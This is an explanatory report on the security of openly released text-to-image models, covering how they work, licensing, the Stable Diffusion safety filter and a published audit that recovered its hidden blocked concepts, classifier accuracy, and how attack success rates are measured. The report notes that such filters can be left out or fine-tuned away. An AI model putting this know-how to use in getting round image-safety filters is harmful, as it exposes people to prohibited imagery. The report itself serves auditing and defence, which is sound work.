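# Security research on openly released text-to-image models: attacks, defences and auditing

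## How open image models work and what release lets outsiders do

Text-to-image models are programs that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Some companies keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the trained parameters, called weights, so anyone with a suitable graphics card can download the model, run it and change it. Open-weight models reached a wide public in August 2022 with the release of Stable Diffusion. Researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway developed it, with computing power from the start-up Stability AI. Several of its inventors later founded Black Forest Labs in Freiburg, whose FLUX models are among the best-known successors.

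Publishers and academics have tried several ways to prevent misuse of open models. A safety filter is a separate program that checks a prompt or a finished image and blocks what it classes as prohibited. Concept erasure changes the model itself so that it no longer produces a chosen object, style or kind of content. A watermark is a signal in the pixels, usually invisible, that a detector can read later. Security researchers measure how well these safeguards resist attack. They also look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model and that appear only with a chosen trigger. A company that runs a model on its own servers can put a safeguard anywhere in the program. Users who download the weights run the whole program themselves, so the strength of a safeguard depends a good deal on where it is in the program.

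### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. Developers train such a model by adding random noise to real pictures and having a network estimate the noise they added. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise in steps, guided by the prompt.

Early diffusion models worked directly on pixels, which took a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that training the strongest ones took 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor, and that generating 50,000 images took about five days on the newer A100. They instead ran the diffusion on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, and expanded it into pixels only at the end. Stable Diffusion uses this design.

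When a user types a prompt such as "a red bicycle leaning against a brick wall", a network called a text encoder first turns the words into lists of numbers. Stable Diffusion's first versions use the text encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI had already trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder has about 123 million parameters. The program then generates a block of random numbers as the starting noise. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, the block measures 64 by 64 by 4, or 16,384 numbers, compared with 786,432 colour values in the finished picture. A whole number called the seed determines the starting noise, so the same seed, prompt and settings on the same machine produce the same image again.

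Most of the work falls to the denoising network, in Stable Diffusion a "U-Net" of about 860 million parameters. It takes in the noisy latent, the step number and the encoded prompt, and it outputs an estimate of the noise. A short routine, the sampler, removes part of that noise, and the cycle repeats, typically a few dozen times. Rombach and colleagues train the network to make this quantity small, on average over images, noise and steps:

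‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

Here ε is the noise the developers added, z_t is the noisy latent at step t, c is the encoded prompt, and ε_θ is the estimate of ε from the network with weights θ.

The prompt influences the image through cross-attention layers, which compute softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V. The queries Q come from the latent, one for each position in the image. The keys K and values V come from the encoded prompt, and d is the number of entries in each query. The product QKᵀ scores how well each position matches each word, and the softmax turns each position's scores into weights that sum to one. A region turning into a wheel therefore draws mostly on "bicycle", and the region behind it on "brick". In this U-Net the text enters only through the matrices that produce K and V, so several erasure methods edit those matrices.

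Once the latent is clean, a decoder converts it into pixels in a single pass. The program can then process the image further. In the original Stable Diffusion release, these later steps included a safety filter and an invisible watermark. Both are code separate from the network that generates the image, so whoever runs the program can choose whether to use them.

### The guidance formula

A denoising network on its own follows a prompt rather loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the correction that later models adopted almost everywhere. At each step the network makes two estimates from the same noisy latent, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference between them. *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025) gives the formula in its most convenient form:

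ε̂ = ε(z_t, ∅) + s · [ε(z_t, c) − ε(z_t, ∅)]

The term ε(z_t, ∅) is the unconditional prediction, the network's estimate of the noise in the latent z_t given only the empty prompt ∅. The conditional prediction, ε(z_t, c), is its estimate given the encoded prompt c. The bracketed term is the change that the prompt makes to the estimate, and s is the weight on that change. The sampler uses the result, ε̂, instead of the network's plain estimate when it removes noise.

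With s = 0, the prompt has no effect. With s = 1, the formula gives the conditional prediction. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that above 1, the sampler also moves away from the unconditional prediction, which ties the images more closely to the prompt and makes them less varied. A common setting for Stable Diffusion is 7.5. At that setting, if the unconditional prediction for one number in the latent is 0.20 and the conditional prediction is 0.30, the guided value is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95, about three times the conditional prediction.

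Notation varies between papers. Ho and Salimans write (1 + w) times the conditional prediction minus w times the unconditional one. This is the same formula with s = 1 + w, so a weight of 0 in their paper is a weight of 1 here.

A single network can supply both estimates because developers randomly hide captions from it during training. For Stable Diffusion, they dropped 10% of the captions in the final rounds. The older technique, classifier guidance, needed a second network that could recognise the contents of noisy images. Ho and Salimans disliked the extra training. They also worried that steering by a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack on that classifier, so good scores on classifier-based measures might partly reflect images that fool classifiers. Their method achieved a similar trade-off between quality and variety without a classifier.

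A real prompt can replace the empty one. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) describes guidance in this general form, with a "negative" prompt whose prediction the sampler moves away from. If the negative prompt is "brick", the wall will probably come out as plaster or wood. Several defences use the same arithmetic with an unwanted concept as the negative prompt, and some erasure methods train the network until its plain conditional prediction already contains the subtraction. After release, users can choose the negative prompt and the guidance weight s, but a trained-in subtraction is part of the network's weights and takes some work to change.

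### What FLUX and its relatives do differently

Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, traces the field from denoising pixels to denoising latents and on to flow matching and rectified flow, the family to which FLUX belongs. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, set out the version behind Stable Diffusion 3. They connect a training image x₀ and a sample of noise ε by a straight line:

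z_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

The point (1 − t)x₀ + tε is the image x₀ at t = 0 and pure noise ε at t = 1, and it moves between them in a straight line at the constant velocity ε − x₀. The network learns to predict that velocity, and generation follows the prediction backwards from noise to image. A perfectly straight path would need only one step, but real paths bend because the network can only predict an average over all the images that could have produced its noisy input. Following a curved path takes many small steps, each of which requires a run of the network.

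The benefit of the change was less clear than the geometry suggests. Esser and colleagues trained 61 variants on two datasets and ranked them under 24 combinations of settings and data. Plain rectified flow had an average rank of 5.67, well behind the older noise-prediction recipe at 2.88. It achieved the best average rank, 1.54, only after they concentrated training on the middle of the path, where the prediction is hardest.

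They also replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture used in language models. The transformer cuts the latent into small patches and puts patches and words into one sequence. Text and image have separate weights but attend to each other, so the representation of "bicycle" changes from layer to layer as the picture forms, whereas every layer of the older U-Net receives the same fixed encoding of the prompt. The new design keeps the text encoder, the latent, the decoder and the guidance formula. For a given z_t, the velocity is (ε − z_t)/(1 − t), which is a shifted and rescaled noise prediction, so the guidance formula works unchanged with velocities in place of noise.

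### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning is further training of a released model on new data. The training objective stays the same, but training starts from the published weights, so the new data can be a tiny fraction of the original set. A shop that wants pictures of its own bicycle might supply a few dozen captioned photographs. The first Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 processor-hours to train and cost about $600,000, which people who adapt it don't have to pay again. Full fine-tuning can change every weight and produces a new file as large as the old one.

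LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that stores its changes in a small add-on file. A network consists largely of matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA leaves W frozen and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with

W + B·A

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. With a "rank" of 8, B has 1,000 rows and 8 columns, A has 8 rows and 1,000 columns, and together they hold 16,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the original. This limits flexibility because B·A can change W's behaviour in only eight independent directions, but that is often enough for a new style or subject. A user can load the add-on, turn its strength up or down, remove it or combine it with others.

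Publishers now plan for fine-tuning. In *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), Black Forest Labs announced a base model specifically for it, with LoRA support in common tools from the first day. LoRA can add a defence or undo one, and it accounts for many of the modified models in circulation.

### Degrees of openness

This report distinguishes three kinds of release. In a hosted release, users send prompts to the company's servers and receive images. The full FLUX 3 models are available only this way. In an open-weight release, outsiders can download and run the trained parameters, whatever else the publisher withholds. A fully open-source release adds the training code and the data, or at least a thorough description of the data, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify the model for any purpose.

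Companies and journalists blur these terms. A Chinese news item, 财经网's *MiniMax H3-Image 开源，10秒内生成4K图像* (2026), calls MiniMax's H3-Image model "open source" in its headline, while the model card places the weights under the company's own community licence. FLUX.2 [dev], released in November 2025, is open-weight but far from open source. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry lists weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, behind a gate that users must pass before downloading. Its compilers also found a model card and a blog post, but no list of data sources, no training code and no technical paper. The licence is non-commercial, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, has not approved it.

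The developers of the first Stable Diffusion went further by publishing code and naming the parts of the public LAION-5B collection they had trained it on, although its licence still ruled out certain uses. An outsider with only the weights can test what a model produces, but needs the training data, or a reliable description of it, to find out what the model was trained on.

| Released | Model | Image generator | Terms for the weights |
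|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Latent diffusion, U-Net | Licence with use restrictions |
| July 2023 | Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 | Larger U-Net, two text encoders | Licence with use restrictions |
| August 2024 | FLUX.1 [dev] and [schnell] | Rectified-flow transformer, 12 billion parameters | Non-commercial for [dev], Apache 2.0 for [schnell] |
| October 2024 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Rectified-flow transformer | Stability AI community licence |
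| November 2025 | FLUX.2 [dev] | Rectified flow | Non-commercial |
| September 2026 | Qwen-Image-2.1 | 7 billion parameters | Research licence |
| October 2026 | FLUX 3 Image Klein | 5.6 billion parameters | FLUX Kommunity License |
| November 2026 | MiniMax H3-Image | Diffusion transformer, 33.1 billion parameters | MiniMax community licence |
| November 2026 | Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B | Autoregressive, about 30 billion parameters | Non-commercial research and evaluation |

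At the start of December 2026, the newest open weights appear to be those of Nvidia's Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B, released on 25 November. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) describes an autoregressive generator rather than a diffusion model. It produces an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces text. 凤凰网's *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026) reports that about 3 billion of its parameters are active at a time. Nvidia's reference set-up uses four H100 data-centre processors.

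The newest diffusion model is H3-Image, which MiniMax announced on 11 November both as downloadable weights and as a hosted service. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 dates from September. The news site gen-ai.news reported in *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1* (2026) that the model's licence covers research and that commercial users need a separate one.

### Who keeps control after release

The operator of a hosted service can tighten its filter overnight, keep logs, close the accounts of people who misuse the service, and withdraw the model. Users cannot keep the old version.

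A publisher of weights has far fewer options. Before release, it can test the model, remove material from the training data, choose the licence and restrict access to the download. Afterwards, it can take down its own page or publish a safer successor, but it cannot recall the copies that people already hold. A licence gives it grounds to sue someone who breaks the terms, which may deter an identifiable business, but the licence does not technically restrict what people can do with a downloaded copy. Anyone with the file can choose the seed, the guidance weight and the surrounding code, fine-tune the model and pass the result on.

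Many companies now offer the same model for download and through their own service. Black Forest Labs does this with FLUX 3 Image Klein, and its service adds "prompt upsampling", which automatically rewrites the user's prompt into a fuller one. A researcher who sends prompts to the service is therefore testing the model together with the rewriting and whatever checks the company runs, and the downloaded model may well behave differently on its own.

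Security researchers distinguish between black-box and white-box access. With black-box access, a tester sees only inputs and outputs, as a customer of a hosted service does. With white-box access, the tester can also inspect the model's weights and internal activity, including the gradients, which show how a small change in the input or in a weight would alter the result. Publishing the weights gives everyone white-box access, including auditors and attackers. Researchers should therefore test defences for open-weight models with white-box access. A black-box test can still show how well a defence works against casual users, or when a company hosts the model behind its own interface.

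### Why Stable Diffusion became the test bed, and how far its results carry

Experiments on downloaded weights are repeatable. Two laboratories can use the same file, prompts and seeds and get nearly the same images, with small differences caused by graphics cards and software versions. If a company changes a hosted model, outsiders can't rerun their earlier experiments. Open weights also let researchers examine the noise prediction at each step, or the attention between a word and a region of the image. Methods that erase concepts from a model need access to the weights because they change them.

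Open models also attracted researchers because they were cheap to run. Stable Diffusion 1.4 runs on an ordinary gaming card, and a study that reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts that yield prohibited content, may need many thousands of images. Cost alone is a weaker reason today, because Black Forest Labs charges from $0.009 for a hosted image of about one megapixel, or around $90 for 10,000. The company also reports that the fast version of the same model takes just under nine seconds per image on an RTX 4070, a consumer card, or about a day for 10,000. However, a hosted service does not give researchers access to gradients or weights, and it can block an account that sends prohibited prompts for a study.

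The newest models are harder to study in this way. At the usual two bytes per parameter, H3-Image needs about 66 GB of memory for its generator alone, more than any single consumer graphics card has. Such memory requirements probably help explain why so many papers still report results on a model from 2022. FLUX 3 Image Klein still suits small laboratories, since a compressed build runs on a card with 8 GB.

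Some of those results should carry over to any open-weight model. Whoever runs the code can leave out a filter that sits outside the network, whatever the architecture. But success rates and erasure scores are measured on one set of weights, and there are specific reasons to expect different numbers on newer ones.

The text encoder has changed most. FLUX.2 encodes prompts with a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, and H3-Image uses Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both text and images. These encoders follow long and indirect descriptions much better than CLIP does, so a prompt that failed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 may work on the newer models. Odd strings that exploited a quirk of CLIP may also stop working. An erasure method that edits the key and value matrices of cross-attention has no exact counterpart in the transformer of Esser and colleagues, where the text representation changes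 in every layer. Adapting the method would require choosing which matrices to edit and testing the result again.

Distillation can reduce the number of sampling steps at which a defence can intervene. The fast version of FLUX 3 Image Klein takes 16 steps, while the base model takes 50. Some distilled models also have guidance trained into their weights and make only one prediction per step, so there is no unconditional prediction for a defence to replace. A defence that works on noise predictions has nothing to act on in an autoregressive model such as Nvidia's, so its designers would have to rebuild it around the choice of the next token.

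## The safety filter shipped with Stable Diffusion

The safety filter in the first public release of Stable Diffusion replaces a picture with a black rectangle if it classes the picture as explicit. The developers added the filter to the code in August 2022, three days before they released the model weights to the public. They published no documentation, so users could read how the filter worked but not which subjects it blocked. Rando, Paleka and colleagues identified those subjects that October in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022). Red teaming means testing a system for ways it can fail, so that its makers can fix them or warn others. The paper appears to be the first public audit of a safeguard on an open image model.

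### How the filter decides

The filter uses CLIP, whose text encoder also processes Stable Diffusion's prompts. CLIP has an image encoder as well, and the two encoders produce similar lists of numbers, called embeddings, for a picture and a caption that fits it. A program can therefore compare a picture with a phrase. Stable Diffusion's developers chose 17 phrases for things to block and stored their embeddings.

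When the model finishes a picture, the filter computes the picture's embedding, which has 768 numbers, and measures its cosine similarity to each stored vector:

cos(v, c) = (v · c) / (‖v‖ ‖c‖)

Here v is the picture's embedding and c is a stored concept vector. Their cosine similarity is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. Each concept has its own threshold, and the filter blocks the picture if any similarity is above the threshold for that concept.

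A toy embedding with three numbers instead of 768 shows how the filter can work or fail. Suppose the first number rises with bare skin, the second with sexual content and the third with scenery, though the numbers in a real embedding don't have such clear meanings. The stored concept is c = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1, and the threshold is 0.50.

- An explicit picture has v = (2, 2, 1), with length 3. Its similarity is (1.2 + 1.6) / 3 = 0.93, and the filter blocks it.
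- A cyclist in shorts has v = (1, 0, 2), with length 2.24. The similarity is 0.6 / 2.24 = 0.27, and the picture passes.
- A swimmer on a beach has v = (2, 0, 1), also with length 2.24. The similarity is 1.2 / 2.24 = 0.54, so the filter blocks a harmless picture.

A threshold of 0.60 would allow the picture of the swimmer, but also any explicit picture that scored 0.55. Raising the threshold blocks fewer harmless pictures but allows more explicit ones, and lowering it does the opposite.

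The real thresholds are much lower, between 0.18 and 0.22, because CLIP's similarity score is usually low even when a phrase fits the picture. Three further vectors, the "special care concepts", represent depictions of children. If a picture is close enough to any of them, all 17 thresholds fall by 0.01. A picture that scores 0.185 against a concept with a threshold of 0.19 would normally pass, but a special-care match would lower the threshold to 0.18 and the picture would be blocked.

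Boykis, in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, reprints the code, which adds the 0.01 to the picture's score instead of subtracting it from the threshold, with the same effect. In a comment beside that line, a programmer warns that a larger adjustment makes the filter stronger but blocks more benign images. The pseudocode in the appendix of Rando and colleagues' paper has the condition backwards, but their main text agrees with the code.

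### What the audit found

A phrase can't be read directly off its embedding, but anyone can run candidate words through the same public encoder and look for a match, as one would test guesses against a stored password. Rando and colleagues used this method to recover 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came very close on the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sexual content rather than violence or gore, and the filter let violent pictures through. It also missed some of the sexual content that its developers meant it to catch.

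After the paper came out, the authors learned that a plain list of the concepts was already in a repository of LAION, the group behind Stable Diffusion's training data. The list confirmed their results. No documentation pointed to it, and the developers had not mentioned it when a user asked them directly what the hidden concepts were.

A small false-positive test used 15 harmless pictures of one public figure, generated from a single prompt with different seeds. The filter blocked 8 of them. It blocked none when the person in the prompt was replaced with either of two other public figures, an unnamed man or an unnamed woman. CLIP apparently places pictures of the first person close to a blocked concept. Fifteen pictures are too few to estimate the rate precisely (a 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 79%), but chance is unlikely to explain the contrast with the other subjects.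 The result also means that a filter can treat people unequally without being designed to.

The filter also made stranger errors, such as matching some abstract images to both a special-care concept and a sexual one. Boykis got a black rectangle instead of a picture of dolphins. The accompanying message suggested another prompt or seed but did not name the concept that the picture had matched.

### The argument over secrecy

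Rando and colleagues shared their findings with the Stable Diffusion team and with the people who had built the model into Hugging Face's software. Both groups acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect and said they had hidden the concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit content.

"Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter" accepts the filter developers' reason for hiding the list of blocked concepts as valid but not sufficient. It cites a principle of computer security, which it traces to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers, that a system's security should not depend on keeping its parts secret. The secrecy barely hindered attackers, since the search for matches took about a minute on a rented graphics processor. It did more harm to honest app developers. Someone building a picture app for children could not know that the filter ignored violence, and so had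 no reason to add a second filter that covered it. A hidden list could also conceal censorship of subjects unrelated to safety. This argument seems right, and a content warning at the top of the documentation would probably have met the filter developers' concern.

Besides publishing the list, they recommend that developers keep a public, up-to-date account of each filter's known failures, similar to the vulnerability databases for ordinary software. They say teams behind popular models should have a written security policy and a named contact for people who find problems. They also recommend releasing new models in stages. Stability AI first released its model only to researchers, but it opened the model to everyone 12 days later, and for most of that time there was no filter to test. They also argue that removing sensitive material from the training data is likely to work much better than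 any output filter, though their audit did not test this.

### Whether deployers keep the filter

Even with better documentation, anyone who runs the downloaded model could leave the filter out, because it is separate from the image generator. The filter can therefore help a school keep explicit pictures off its website, but it does little to stop someone who wants to make them.

Newer detectors, like the older classifiers, are extra code around the generator. *InGuard* (2026) describes detectors such as FlowGuard, which inspect the partly formed image during denoising and can stop the process early. The older classifiers run only once the image is complete.

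Publishers have turned to licences to require filtering or review. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev* model card, the repository includes input and output filters for sexual and similar content and for material that infringes intellectual property. The company also filtered the training data and fine-tuned the model for safety before release. The company may contact known deployers at random to verify that they use filters or manual review. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* requires users either to run content filters or to review images for unlawful or infringing content before they distribute or display them. The second option seems to require little of a person who makes images and shows them to nobody, although the licence separately forbids generating unlawful content. The company offers its own filters "as is", without warranty.

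Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms*, revised in August 2026, give the same choice to businesses in the EU that host the model themselves. The company reserves the right to require filters it supplies or endorses, but states that it has no control over customers' filtering.

The American company Krea requires deployers of its Krea 2 image model to take "reasonable and appropriate" filtering measures, which can include software, a commercial service or human reviewers (Krea, 2026). Its licence names three open-source classifiers as examples, without endorsing them: NudeNet, a detector from Falconsai, and the Stable Diffusion filter that Rando and colleagues had audited almost four years earlier.

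Some releases come with no such duty. Black Forest Labs offers the 4-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2 [klein] under the Apache 2.0 licence and the 9-billion-parameter version under the non-commercial licence. Its June 2026 help page, *Can I use the API for a commercial application?*, describes the Apache 2.0 licence as "fully open, no restrictions". The smaller version's model card, *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, lists non-consensual intimate imagery among the uses it rules out, but adds that nothing in the card restricts or modifies the licence.

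### How well the classifiers work

The published comparisons don't make it easy for a deployer to choose a filter. The usual starting point is *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which labelled about 10,000 real and AI-generated images in 11 categories of harm and tested eight classifiers on them, including Stable Diffusion's filter. It reports F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged images that really are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags). The average F1 was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. Classifiers trained only on real photographs, including NudeNet, did worse on AI-generated images. These results are less certain because the three human annotators agreed only moderately on the labels, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what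 chance would produce.

*From Seed to Harvest* (2025) ran three classifiers on the same generated images, made from test prompts in four categories of harm. One of the three, Q16, also compares CLIP embeddings with stored vectors, but its designers learned the vectors from images with human moral ratings instead of taking them from phrases. The shares of images that each classifier flagged were far apart:

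| Category | NudeNet | Q16 | Stable Diffusion filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 31% | 6% | 41% |
| Hate | 31% | 14% | 27% |
| Sexual | 36% | 6% | 40% |
| Violent | 26% | 20% | 38% |

The Stable Diffusion filter flagged 38% of the violent category, although it has no concept for violence, and it flagged slightly more of the bias category than of the sexual one. Some of those pictures may also have contained nudity and others were probably false positives like the swimmer, but the flag rate alone doesn't show how many there were of each.

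*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three classifiers with human judgements of 400 generated images, which two annotators labelled as safe or unsafe. The Stable Diffusion filter matched the annotators' agreed labels on 59.0% of the images, the classifier from an earlier project called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and a service called Moderation API on 89.2%. The filter probably did poorly partly because it focuses on sexual content, while the annotators also considered other kinds of unsafe content.

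Vision-language models, which can answer questions about a picture, cover more kinds of harm, but they are not reliably better. In *KidsNanny*, Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026) tested several classifiers on the 1,054 images in UnsafeBench's sexual category, 683 of them unsafe. They work for a company that sells one of the products tested, which came first with 81.4% accuracy. Falconsai's detector, one of Krea's three examples, was right about 91% of the images it flagged but missed more than 59% of the unsafe ones. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, reached 80.4% accuracy and took over four seconds per image.

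Google's ShieldGemma 2 had an accuracy of 64.8%, the same as a program that flagged every image in the set. Its accuracy and F1 score together imply that it flagged about 298 of the 371 safe images. Google's researchers had reported an F1 score of 64.2% for this category, lower than the 76.7% measured here. Panchal and colleagues suggest that the threshold, the wording of the instructions or the choice of images might explain the difference. They also tested for false positives on 11,685 other photographs, and every classifier passed about 99% of them. That collection leaves out pictures of people, so the test doesn't measure how often a classifier would block harmless images of people, such as swimmers.

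ShieldGemma 2 made the opposite error in *Going PLACES* (2026), a study in which participants in the Global South collected images they considered harmful. With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier rated 55.5% of these images safe. It most often missed those that participants had marked as sexually explicit, even though sexual content is one of the three categories it checks for. The other two are violence and dangerous content. The participants' idea of harm was wider than these three categories, which may explain some of the other misses.

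Thresholds vary even between studies that use the same detector. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) sets NudeNet's threshold at 0.8 because the detector raises many false alarms at lower settings. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses 0.6. Both papers measure how well a defence suppresses nudity, so an image that NudeNet scores at 0.7 would count as a failure in the second paper but not in the first.

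## Testing how often a model produces prohibited images

Researchers also use these classifiers to test image models. They run a set of prompts through a model, have a detector or a human labeller judge each picture, and report the share judged to contain prohibited content. When the testers are trying to make the model produce such content, papers usually call this share the attack success rate. The rate also depends on the prompts, the number of pictures per prompt and the judge, so two papers can report very different rates for the same model weights.

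### Building a test

Testers can collect prompts from real users, write their own or have a language model generate them. They can use a random sample of users' prompts to estimate how often ordinary use produces prohibited images, and prompts written by specialists to test how well the model resists deliberate attempts to produce them. Publishing the prompts lets other laboratories repeat the test, but developers can also train against them, in which case a low rate of prohibited images may not hold for other prompts.

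The same prompt can give a harmless picture with one seed and a prohibited one with another. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* therefore generated ten pictures per prompt from each model, or 82,880 pictures for 8,288 combinations of prompt and model. The study switched off all external filters to measure the models alone. It classified the pictures with Moderation API, the classifier that had agreed best with its human annotators. A prompt's "unsafe score" is the share of its ten pictures that the classifier flags.

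Another convention counts a prompt as a success for the attacker if any of its pictures is prohibited. If each picture independently has a 10% chance of being prohibited, the chance that at least one of ten pictures is prohibited is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With 50 pictures it is about 99.5%. A reported "attack success" rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the number of pictures generated per prompt.

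An average failure rate can also hide how failures are spread across prompts. Suppose one model produces a prohibited image 10% of the time on every prompt, while another always produces one on 10% of prompts and never on the rest. Both have an average failure rate of 10%. But if each prompt is run ten times, about 65% of prompts will produce at least one prohibited image on the first model, compared with 10% on the second. The second model would probably be easier to fix, because its failures come from a limited set of prompts.

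Ten pictures from one prompt give a less precise estimate of the rate of prohibited images than ten pictures from ten prompts, so adding prompts usually helps more than adding seeds. For example, if a test of 1,000 independent pictures measured a rate of 20%, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. If the pictures came from 100 prompts, with ten pictures per prompt and a correlation of 0.5 between pictures from the same prompt, the variance would be 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large, and the margin would grow to 5.8 points.

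If a model produces no prohibited images in 300 independent attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, because the upper 95% confidence limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts. That may be good enough for mild gore on a hobby site, but it is weak assurance about sexual images of children.

Testers must decide how to count black rectangles, refusals and garbled pictures. If they count them as safe, the test measures the whole system, including its filters. Counting them as safe also favours bad models, because a model that can't follow a prompt will seldom produce what an attacker wants, and a defence that ruined every picture would score 0%, the best possible result. A useful test therefore also checks how well the model handles harmless prompts.

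The result also depends on what counts as "prohibited". Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) described tests by The Guardian in which several chatbots removed religious head coverings from simulated portraits but refused some requests to remove dresses. A nudity detector would not flag any of the pictures without a hijab. *FVH-Bench* (2026), a recent benchmark, focuses on harms beyond overtly harmful imagery, where such a detector would be of little use.

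### How detector error changes the rate

Let r be the true share of prohibited pictures, t the share of prohibited pictures that the detector flags, and f the share of harmless pictures that it flags by mistake. The reported rate is

reported rate = t · r + f · (1 − r)

Suppose a detector flags 80% of prohibited pictures and 4% of harmless ones, and a laboratory uses it to test a model before and after adding a defence. The numbers are invented:

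| | Before the defence | After the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Prohibited pictures | 500 | 50 |
| Prohibited pictures flagged | 400 | 40 |
| Harmless pictures flagged | 380 | 398 |
| True rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Reported rate | 7.8% | 4.4% |

The defence removed 90% of the prohibited pictures, but the reported rate fell by only 44%. This detector would report a rate of about 4% even for a perfectly safe model, so the test can hardly distinguish a good defence from an excellent one. When prohibited pictures are common, the detector undercounts them instead, and would report just under 50% if the true rate were 60%.

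A laboratory that knows t and f can solve the formula for the true rate:

r = (reported rate − f) / (t − f)

This gives the correct rates of 5% and 0.5% for the two columns, but the result is very sensitive to f when failures are rare. If the laboratory took f to be 3.5%, it would estimate the true rate after the defence at about 1.2%, more than double the correct figure. If it took f to be 4.5%, it would get a negative rate. The laboratory would have to measure f on pictures much like those in the test, because published comparisons of classifiers show that error rates vary a lot from one collection to another.

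Comparing two models is harder still because t and f may differ between them. For example, a detector might miss a larger share of prohibited paintings than of prohibited photographs, which would make a model that tends to produce paintings seem safer than it is. A similar problem arises if designers tune a defence against the detector later used to evaluate it, because the model may have learned to avoid triggering that detector without fully avoiding the prohibited content.

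People can label the images instead, but labelling is slow, expensive and unpleasant, and labellers disagree, as the three annotators of UnsafeBench did. A reasonable compromise is to run the detector on every image and have people label a random sample of both flagged and unflagged images. Checking only the flagged images would reveal false alarms but not the prohibited images the detector missed.

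### I2P, a list of prompts from real users

For several years the usual test was I2P, short for Inappropriate Image Prompts. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues published it in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), which also presents a method of the same name for steering a model away from unwanted content. I2P has 4,703 prompts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. All the prompts come from Lexica, a searchable collection of images made with Stable Diffusion and their prompts.

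Schramowski and colleagues generated ten pictures for each prompt and counted a picture as inappropriate if either of two classifiers, Q16 or NudeNet, flagged it. Overall, 39% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 were inappropriate, and the figure was 52% for prompts in the "shocking" category. A text classifier rated only about 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, so a filter for offensive language would have let nearly all of them through.

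A random sample of users' prompts would have given a much lower rate than 39%. Lexica's search compared the search term with the pictures, not with the words of the prompts, so the list consists largely of prompts that had already produced a picture resembling something like "violence" on some version of Stable Diffusion. Counting pictures flagged by either detector probably raised the figure too. If two detectors each flag 4% of harmless pictures, and their errors are independent, at least one of them flags 7.8%.

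The way I2P was built also makes later models look safer than they are. Prompts selected because they produced prohibited images on one model will usually do so less often on any other, even if the other is no safer overall. I2P also dates from the time of CLIP text encoders, when users filled their prompts with artists' names and strings of keywords, and a current model may respond to the same words quite differently.

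I2P also cannot test image editing, because it contains only text. Many current models accept uploaded pictures, including Qwen-Image-2.1, which combines generation and editing in a single workflow, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026). Altering a photograph of a real person is a different kind of misuse from generating an invented person from a description, and it needs its own tests. I2P is still useful for comparing a new defence with older ones on the same old model, but it is a poor measure of whether a 2026 model is safe.

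### Unsafe pictures from harmless prompts

Most tests assume a user who wants the prohibited picture. *ART*, short for Automatic Red-Teaming (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), tested whether models also produce unsafe pictures for users who don't want them. It counted a case as a failure only if one set of classifiers labelled the prompt harmless and another labelled the picture unsafe. Popular open models, including versions of Stable Diffusion, produced unsafe pictures even under this stricter definition.

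A prompt filter can't prevent prohibited images that come from harmless prompts. Someone who asks for a medieval battle, for example, may get more gore than they wanted. Only checking the image or changing the model would protect them. These failures matter more to an ordinary app developer than attack success rates do, because most customers aren't attackers.

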